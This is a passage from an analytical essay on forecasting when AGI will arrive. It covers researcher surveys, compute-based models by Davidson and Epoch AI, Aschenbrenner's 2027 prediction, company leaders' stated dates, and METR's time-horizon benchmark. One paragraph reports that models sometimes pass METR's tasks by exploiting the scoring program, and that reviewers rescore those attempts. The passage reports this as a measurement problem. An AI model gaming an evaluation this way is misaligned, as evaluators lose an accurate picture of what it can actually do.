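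In 2024 the response rate fell to 10%. The authors also cautioned that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because the survey finds people through their publications and those companies have been publishing less at the conferences it uses. These researchers are the most likely to have seen unreleased models, and having too few of them may have made the 2042 date too late. But they also work for companies that benefit from optimism about AI, so including more of them would not necessarily have made the forecast more accurate.

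### Forecasts for single tasks

The surveys also contain shorter-term predictions. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a song that listeners could not distinguish from one by a particular hit artist. Each respondent considered four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. The pooled answers gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The exceptions included solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, which respondents expected AI to do about 20 years later than writing a bestselling novel.

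Respondents' forecasts were most clearly too late for writing simple Python code from a specification and a few examples. According to 80,000 Hours, the 2022 respondents did not expect AI to do this until around 2027. The 2023 respondents moved the date to 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. The mistake looks worse because the survey counted a task as "feasible" as soon as a leading laboratory could build a system for it in under a year. Respondents therefore underestimated what existing models could do, as well as what future models would do.

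Part of the delay may come from the method. AI Impacts kept every task from the 2016 survey on the list, even if AI could already do it. The fitted curves start at the date of the survey, so a task that AI can already do gets a 50% date at least slightly in the future. This can explain a delay of a few months more easily than one of two years.

For 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had, and for three they gave earlier dates. Some of the 15 may be tasks on which AI progressed more slowly than expected, and others may be tasks it had already achieved. If the 2016 respondents expected a task to become feasible in 2021 and somebody achieved it that year, respondents to the next survey could still only give a date after mid-2022, which would count as a move later.

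The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is less affected, because the surveys were so close together. Dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks they shared and later for 11, and the average change was one year. The HLMI date moved by 13 years. These changes don't necessarily conflict, because the dates for tasks expected within a few years could not move as much.

The error about Python code is weak evidence that the HLMI date is also too late. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the hardest tasks, which are automated last. People can predict too late a date for AI to write a sorting program and still predict the right date, or even too early a date, for it to install the wiring in a house.

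## 2023 and 2024: counting computing power, and company leaders who name years

Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had thought little about when machines would overtake people. In 2023 and 2024, a few forecasters adapted Cotra's biological anchors method, which estimates the date from computing power. Davidson allowed for AI speeding up AI research before it can do all of that research. Epoch AI used a measure of how well models predict text instead of the comparison with brains.

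### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, computing power and algorithms improve at rates that don't depend on how capable AI already is. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, added that dependence. In his model, AI becomes more capable as effective compute grows, so it gradually takes over research tasks. An AI that can do a fifth of a researcher's work leaves the researcher more time for the rest, so chips and algorithms improve faster, which brings the remaining tasks within AI's reach sooner. Epoch AI coded the model, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where people can change the inputs.

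Davidson's main result, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Davidson's central estimate put AI that can do every job in the early 2040s, roughly a decade before the median estimate from biological anchors.

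A much simpler model than Davidson's shows why the feedback matters. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research in almost no time, and the same human staff do the rest. Research then runs at

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times its old speed. That is 1.25 times at 20% automation, twice at 50% and ten times at 90%. Suppose also that going from 20% to 100% takes four orders of magnitude of effective compute, which normally grows tenfold a year, and that automation rises evenly along the way. Without feedback, this takes four years. If all of the growth speeds up along with research, it takes 1.6 years. If only the half that comes from better algorithms speeds up, because people still have to build and install the chips, it takes 2.1 years.

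Once AI does all the research, the pace depends on how much harder new ideas are to find. Let *r* be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes

$$2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and progress slows down. The difference between those two values is small compared with the uncertainty, since the leading companies no longer publish how efficient their algorithms are.

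The formula also assumes that researchers are the only scarce input. If they spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, a million more of them will help less than the formula implies. Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report and gave him five arguments for later dates.

### Epoch AI's direct approach

Cotra had estimated the compute requirement from brains and evolution. *Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, estimates it from language models themselves. It starts from a formula that DeepMind researchers had fitted to the results of many training runs:

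$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants. As the model and its data grow, the loss falls toward *E*, which Barnett and Besiroglu interpret as the unpredictability of human writing.

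The distance between *L* and *E* has a useful meaning. Imagine a judge who reads a text token by token and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. If she weighs the evidence perfectly, each token of human writing shifts the logarithm of her odds by *L* − *E* on average. To reach odds of 100 to 1 she needs a total shift of ln 100, or 4.6, so the number of tokens she has to read is about

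$$k = \frac{4.6}{L-E}$$

Liu writes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving this part of the loss doubles the time the judge needs. If even an expert would need to read several whole papers to tell the model from a talented scientist, the model can presumably do the thinking that goes into writing a paper. For this reason, *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* uses scientific research as its example.

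DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By DeepMind's formula, its loss was about 0.25 above *E*, so a perfect judge could tell its text from human writing after about 18 tokens. For a model to go undetected through a 5,000-token paper, that 0.25 would have to shrink by a factor of about 270. Each halving takes roughly 90 times as much compute, so training such a model would take about 4 × 10³⁹ FLOP, which is between Cotra's long-horizon and evolution anchors.

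But no human reader is a perfect judge. If a human expert gets only a fiftieth of the available evidence from each token, the requirement falls to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the growth rate in the simple version of Cotra's model, the requirement for a perfect judge gives a date of 2063, and the lower one gives 2034. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore had to model how well people can tell texts apart as well as how language models improve, and a guess about readers can move the date by nearly thirty years.

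*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* presents its method as an upper limit because a model can be better than people at a task and still be easy to tell apart from them, so developers may not need to make a perfect mimic. A commenter on the same post objected that *E* might only be the lowest loss a particular design can reach, with no necessary connection to human ability. If so, a model could get very close to *E* and still write nothing like a scientist, and the method would not give an upper limit.

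Sempere (2023), in the commissioned *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant. The approach replaces some speculation about brains with measured trends, but the measurements come from models far smaller than the one it is used to predict.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the computing requirement with trends in algorithms, spending and the price of computation. It concludes that AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth is likely within several decades if these trends continue, but warns that this is not the authors' overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, also from 2023, gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

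Another commenter on the post altered the preset scenarios in Davidson's model and got dates from 2029 to 2044. Raising the return on software research, the *r* above, from 1.25 to 2.5 changed the range to 2027–2033. So even forecasters who agreed on how much compute AGI needs could get dates a decade apart if they disagreed about how fast research would speed up.

### Aschenbrenner's sum

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the first, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measured how many orders of magnitude (which he called OOMs) effective compute had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and asked whether it would grow as much again by the end of 2027. He did not estimate how much compute AGI requires.

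| Source of progress | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling", not in the total | From a raw text predictor to a chatbot | From a chatbot to an agent that can replace a remote worker |

His best guess of five orders of magnitude is slightly high. He thought two more orders of magnitude of training compute were very likely and three only plausible. Adding two for compute to his best guess of two for algorithms gives four, a 10,000-fold increase rather than the 100,000-fold increase in his summary. His trends of half an order of magnitude a year for compute and the same for algorithms also give four over four years, or 4.8 if one counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the difference is not large. But four is below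 the whole range for the earlier jump, while five is well inside it.

He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Later in the essay he made the stronger claim that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". As *Summary of Situational Awareness* notes, he gave no probability. He defined AGI as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, but also wrote that it could do basically all jobs that people can do remotely. AI could meet the first definition well before the second. He thought this hardly mattered, because automated researchers would soon solve whatever problems remained.

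Even if the sum is right, another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could still fall far short of AGI. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a PhD. The comparison is based mostly on exams. A high-school student who passes the same exams as GPT-4 can also learn a summer job within a few weeks and remember it the next year, which GPT-4 could not do. Aschenbrenner knew that GPT-4 was uneven in this way, but he thought it already had most of the raw intelligence needed.

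As a rough check, the formula behind the direct approach implies that five orders of magnitude of effective compute cut the avoidable part of the loss to about a sixth, whether the starting point is GPT-2 or GPT-4. The two jumps are equal in that sense, and after either one a judge would need about six times as much text to recognize the newer model's text as machine-written. But Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes of human work. Six times that is perhaps half an hour, and research projects take months. The comparison is only suggestive, because the length of a convincing text differs from the length of a manageable project, but it implies that larger training runs would not be enough by themselves.

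Aschenbrenner's answer was "unhobbling", his term for removing practical limits on how a model can use its abilities. Models in 2024 had no long-term memory, could not use a computer as people do, and mostly answered without thinking first. Similar fixes had already raised GPT-4's score on a set of METR tasks from 5% as a raw text predictor to 20% at release, and to nearly 40% with better training and tools.

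He expected the largest gains to come from letting models think for longer. At about 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of human thought and millions correspond to months, a difference of four orders of magnitude in computation per answer. In a study of the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra computation during play had improved results about as much as one order of magnitude of extra training. If language models were similar, longer thinking could match the effect of three orders of magnitude of training compute, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so there was little reason to expect the same ratio for research. But the general idea was good, and three months later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

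Aschenbrenner also took the shortage of training data seriously. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and a large copy of the public internet contained about 30 trillion with duplicates removed. Under DeepMind's recipe, a model trained with 100 times Llama 3's compute would need about ten times its data, or 150 trillion tokens, which is five passes through the whole collection. A thousand times the compute would take about 16 passes, and research he cited had found that repetition beyond that adds almost nothing. He wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out", but he guessed that companies would find a solution, such as having models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes.

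The essay therefore makes a good case that AI would improve a great deal by 2027, but a weaker one that the result would be AGI. In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the forecasts in the whole series and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics.

### His letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to invest based on these views. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, though it was still up 88.5% for the year to September. The 167-page investor letter disclosing the loss soon appeared online. It is dated 24 November, although Mint gives 28 November.

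The longest quotations are in Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile account. According to it, Aschenbrenner thinks AI progress is already running at 1.5 to 2 times its old pace because AI does part of the research. His other forecasts are:

- 2027 will bring three years' worth of progress, with a modelled range of two to six.
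- Anthropic's AI, Claude, will have fully automated half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027.
- Superhuman automated AI researchers will exist by the end of 2027, and "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, unless governments ban it. He gives a 10% chance that a catastrophe leads them to shut AI down completely.

His date has barely moved since 2024. The essay predicted that AI would do a researcher's work by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. The letter raises the first target from a human-level researcher to a superhuman one. Huxiu's *前OpenAI研究员阿申布伦纳：AI已开始加速自身研发，2028年或迎来超级智能* (2026), a Chinese summary, adds that he expects a shortage of chips for experiments and the need for human judgement to limit the speed-up. It also reports his figure that Anthropic's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. Since the overall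 speed-up is at most twofold, little of AI progress seems to depend on writing more code.

The automation forecast comes from fitting S-shaped curves to Anthropic's own ratings of its work. For the most advanced level of automation, according to the letter, no task has ever received that rating and the curve is an assumption. The forecast can still be checked soon, because on a standard logistic curve, a share that reaches 50% in June 2027 and 95% that November would already be at about 5% in January.

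Aschenbrenner has a lot to gain if people believe him. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that Anthropic is one of his fund's largest bets and that his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The fund's losses are weak evidence for or against his AGI date, because they came from borrowed money and a fall in chip stocks.

### The years company leaders have named

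The heads of AI companies have mostly given dates without showing a calculation. The table below covers Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. Altman's statements come from an OpenAI blog post, his essay *The Intelligence Age* and a post on X. Amodei's come from three essays, *Machines of Loving Grace*, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and from two interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The others spoke mainly in interviews and at public events.

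| Who | When | Target | Date given | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2023 | AI that exceeds experts in most fields and does as much work as one of the largest companies | Conceivably within ten years | – |
| | September 2024 | Superintelligence, undefined | Possibly in "a few thousand days", perhaps longer | – |
| | October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a company goal that it might miss | – |
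| Amodei | August 2023 | AI that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Possibly in two or three years | – |
| | October 2024 | "Powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to work alone for days or weeks | As early as 2026, possibly much later | – |
| | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | Most likely 2026–2027 | – |
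| | January 2026 | Powerful AI | In as little as one to two years, possibly much longer | – |
| | February 2026 | A data centre full of such systems | Within ten years | 90% |
| Hassabis | May 2023 | AGI, undefined | A few years, maybe within a decade | – |
| | January 2025 | AGI: all the cognitive abilities people have | Three to five years | – |
| | March 2025 | The same | Five to ten years | – |
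| | July 2025 | The same | By 2030 | 50% |
| Musk | July 2023 | AI smarter than any human | Five or six years | – |
| | April 2024 | AGI: smarter than the smartest human | Probably 2025, or within two years | – |
| | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | – |
| Legg | October 2023 | AGI: the cognitive tasks people can typically do | By 2028 | 50% |
| | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI", with much the same definition | By 2028 | 50% |
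| | November 2026 | AGI | By 2028 | 65% |

Few of these forecasts can be scored, because only Amodei, Hassabis and Legg gave numerical probabilities, and forecasters keep changing what they are predicting. Altman first predicted AI that exceeds experts, then superintelligence, then an automated researcher, so his dates can't show whether he became more optimistic. His "a few thousand days" could mean 2030 or 2035.

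80,000 Hours says company leaders expect AGI in two to five years and seem to have shortened their estimates. That description fits early 2025 better than the whole period. Musk moved his date from 2028 or 2029 to 2025 or 2026 within nine months, then pushed it back by about a year. Amodei also pushed back his earliest dates, from 2025 or 2026 to 2027 or 2028, but he was by then predicting AI on the level of a Nobel laureate rather than a well-educated person, which is a much harder target. Hassabis said three to five years in January 2025 and five to ten years in March. Nothing in AI changed enough in those two months to explain the difference, so he was probably speaking loosely at least once.

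When Aschenbrenner's letter appeared, Musk agreed that superintelligence and robots would far surpass people at everything but said the exact timing was crucial for investors, according to *Изтекло писмо разбуни инвеститорите*, a Bulgarian news report citing *Fortune*.

Legg's forecast is the most informative because he has kept the same date since before DeepMind existed. In 2011 he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. If the probability rose in a straight line between those dates, it would have reached 38% by the end of 2025. Since AGI had not arrived by then, the 2011 forecast implied only a 19% chance that it would arrive by 2028 (12/62). He still said 50% in December 2025, so he had in effect become much more optimistic.

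In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Legg had raised his estimate to 65% after researchers produced a run of scientific results with AI. One was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had passed independent technical checks but which the institute that offers a prize for it had not yet accepted. Reports of Legg's forecast leave it unclear whether he meant "before 2028", thirteen months away at the time, or "by the end of 2028", twenty-five months away.

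There are good reasons to discount all these dates. The leaders are self-selected, like the AGI researchers in Armstrong's count, and a company that promises AGI in two years can more easily raise money and hire people. Legg published his date before he had a company to promote, which is evidence against the idea that leaders name dates only for publicity, but it doesn't remove the selection effect. Amodei has argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, which suggests that he believes his own forecasts and isn't just trying to attract investors, although warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful can also help to advertise it.

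The leaders' main advantage is that they see systems before the public does. This should help most with forecasts for the next year or so, and Todd found that their recent short-range predictions had been only a little too optimistic. It helps much less with a date five or ten years away, which depends on problems that even the companies haven't solved.

Outsiders can check some of what company leaders say about their unreleased systems. In November 2026 many forecasters shortened their timelines after a METR report from inside Anthropic. Zvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have believed Anthropic and OpenAI months earlier. But the companies profit from being believed, so it was reasonable to give more weight to METR.

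## March 2025: the length of tasks AI can finish becomes a measure to extrapolate

Cotra, Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner measured what goes into a model, mainly computation, and then had to estimate how capable the result would be. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR proposed measuring capability itself, by the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR calls this the time horizon, and forecasters soon built on it, beginning with the *AI 2027* scenario a month later. The AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

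A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish, not how long the model works on them. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One example is picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that METR counts as taking eight hours each. Code scores every task.

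METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the longer tasks. Its own staff did the shortest ones. Together they made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average would be. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

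Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and the fit finds the values of *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

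$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 1, so the model's time horizon is two hours. The odds of success are 120/30, or 4 to 1, on the half-hour tasks and 120/480, or 1 to 4, on the eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks new results, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task.

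### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

In the example, the model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Success falls gradually with length because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. With *β* at 1, halving a task's length doubles the odds of success, so it takes two halvings to get from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A 95% success rate needs odds of 19 to 1, which the example model would reach only on tasks of about six minutes or less.

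Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the usual graph makes AI look more capable than it is. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability is the technology's main problem and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He is right that requiring more reliability shortens the horizon, but it has had little effect on how fast the horizon grows. In the paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. At that pace, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 14 to 18 months after the 50% horizon does.

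Marcus also points out that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring such rates would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at those rates, which is reasonable but untested.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR (2026) recalculated the series in January 2026 after enlarging the collection to 228 tasks. In the table, the figure for GPT-2 comes from the original paper, those for the next five models from the January recalculation, and those for the last two from METR's later measurements.

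| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
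| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The January figures for recent models are slightly too high. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. It later reported that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

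The doubling time depends on which models and which tasks one includes. These are METR's figures from January, before the correction:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks | Growth per year on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the first row uses those models' original estimates in both columns. In the other two rows, the new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. On the revised tasks, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them is steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

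Short periods also contain few models. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Five months later, METR's figure for the two years together, on the same 170 tasks, was 109 days. Estimates from mid-2026 mostly fall between these extremes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in May, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June.

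ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and horizons would have grown faster than the graph shows.

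The statistician William Fithian questioned the scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 probably exaggerate the pace somewhat. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 between February and November 2025, which is one doubling every 113 days. That estimate is rough because it uses only two models with wide uncertainty intervals.

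### Extrapolating to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month, which they counted as 167 working hours. As in Moravec's calculation, the wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time. A month is 31.3 times Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes (167 × 60 / 320), or just under five doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | A one-month horizon arrives |
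|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 15 months | February 2027 |
| About 4 months (readings in mid-2026) | 20 months | July 2027 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 21 months | September 2027 |
| 196.5 days (models since 2019) | 32 months | July 2028 |

Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the doubling time. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the dates move one or two months later. If every horizon were ten times too long, the dates would move 10 to 21 months later. Using the slowest trend instead of the fastest moves them 17 months later, even if the horizon is right.

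The paper's central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the estimate was 2027. Kwa and colleagues stressed that the interval did not account for their two largest uncertainties, whether the trend would change and whether results on these tasks carry over to real work. They expected training models as agents, and eventually AI's contribution to research, to speed up the trend, but they expected limits on the growth of computing power to slow it.

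METR chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. It also cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had defined a "1-month AGI" as an AI that beats most knowledgeable people at any task they have a month to do. Ngo's standard covers all kinds of work, while METR's covers software and related research. A one-month horizon in February 2027 would therefore mean that a model completes about half of a set of month-long, clearly specified software tasks. If the usual ratio between task lengths at 50% and 80% success held, the model would reach 80% success only on tasks of 28 to 42 hours, or about a working week.

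There is no agreed horizon that would count as AGI. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite one, since it could do whatever a person can, however long that takes. A quantity that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite, so anyone who derives an AGI date from the trend must either choose a finite threshold or assume that the doublings speed up. Raising the threshold from one month to ten delays the predicted date by 10 to 21 months, and the graph gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

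### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are almost all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other skills, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. Each factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so some kinds of work could be years behind software even if horizons double at the same rate in every field.

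The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, they involve no other people or AI agents, and a single mistake rarely carries a penalty. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But performance was improving at a similar rate on both, which is METR's main reason to think the trend is relevant to real work. Even the messiest tasks, however, had automatic scoring.

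A person's familiarity with the job also greatly affects how long a task takes. METR gave five real problems from its own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One problem took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer five. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, so METR recommends reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. Measured against the maintainers, Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon would shrink to between 18 and 64 minutes. Five problems are too few to establish the ratio, but it is to be expected that maintainers would be faster.

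Another bias makes the models look less capable than they are. The task lengths are based only on people who succeeded, and often fewer than half did on the longest tasks. When METR applied its method to its human testers, whom it paid for up to eight hours per task, their horizon was about 1.5 hours. METR considers that figure artificially low because its payments encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

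The best evidence about real work comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

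METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons if each group of tasks is assigned a single length in the middle of its range. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is well below the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6 in February, though the growth rate is fairly similar. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar result from more detailed data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overstate how fast AI is improving at real research.

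Naam makes a strong case about the length of tasks AI can finish, but a weaker one about how fast that length is growing. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they probably choose harder ones as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But if models were learning to do more kinds of long task while still failing unpredictably on short ones, the length of tasks they finish at an 80% success rate would be expected to grow slowly. An employer who wants to leave an AI unsupervised needs that higher success rate.

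### The tasks run out

By early 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR, warns against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. The low end of that estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, is no higher than the January estimate for Opus 4.5. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) suggested, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the graph might soon be obsolete.

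On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The method estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a model fails only a few, the estimate falls beyond the longest well-tested tasks, and small changes in the data shift it a lot. Mythos's 80% horizon, only about three hours, was still measurable, which supports Marcus's point that the task collection had plenty of room left at higher success rates.

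Cheating made the problem worse, because a model can sometimes pass by exploiting the program that scores it instead of doing the work. METR's reviewers search for such attempts and rescore them. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider either figure robust. The lower figure put the model slightly behind Opus 4.6, while the higher one put it past the one-month mark, eight months before the earliest date in the extrapolation above.

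METR's next measurements used more than the original tasks. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests of public models. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an *MIT Technology Review* article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the designs useful.

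## April to December 2025: the AI 2027 scenario and the model behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published a few weeks after METR introduced the time horizon, used that measure in a scenario that ends with superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland led the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten rewrote their text to make it easier to read.

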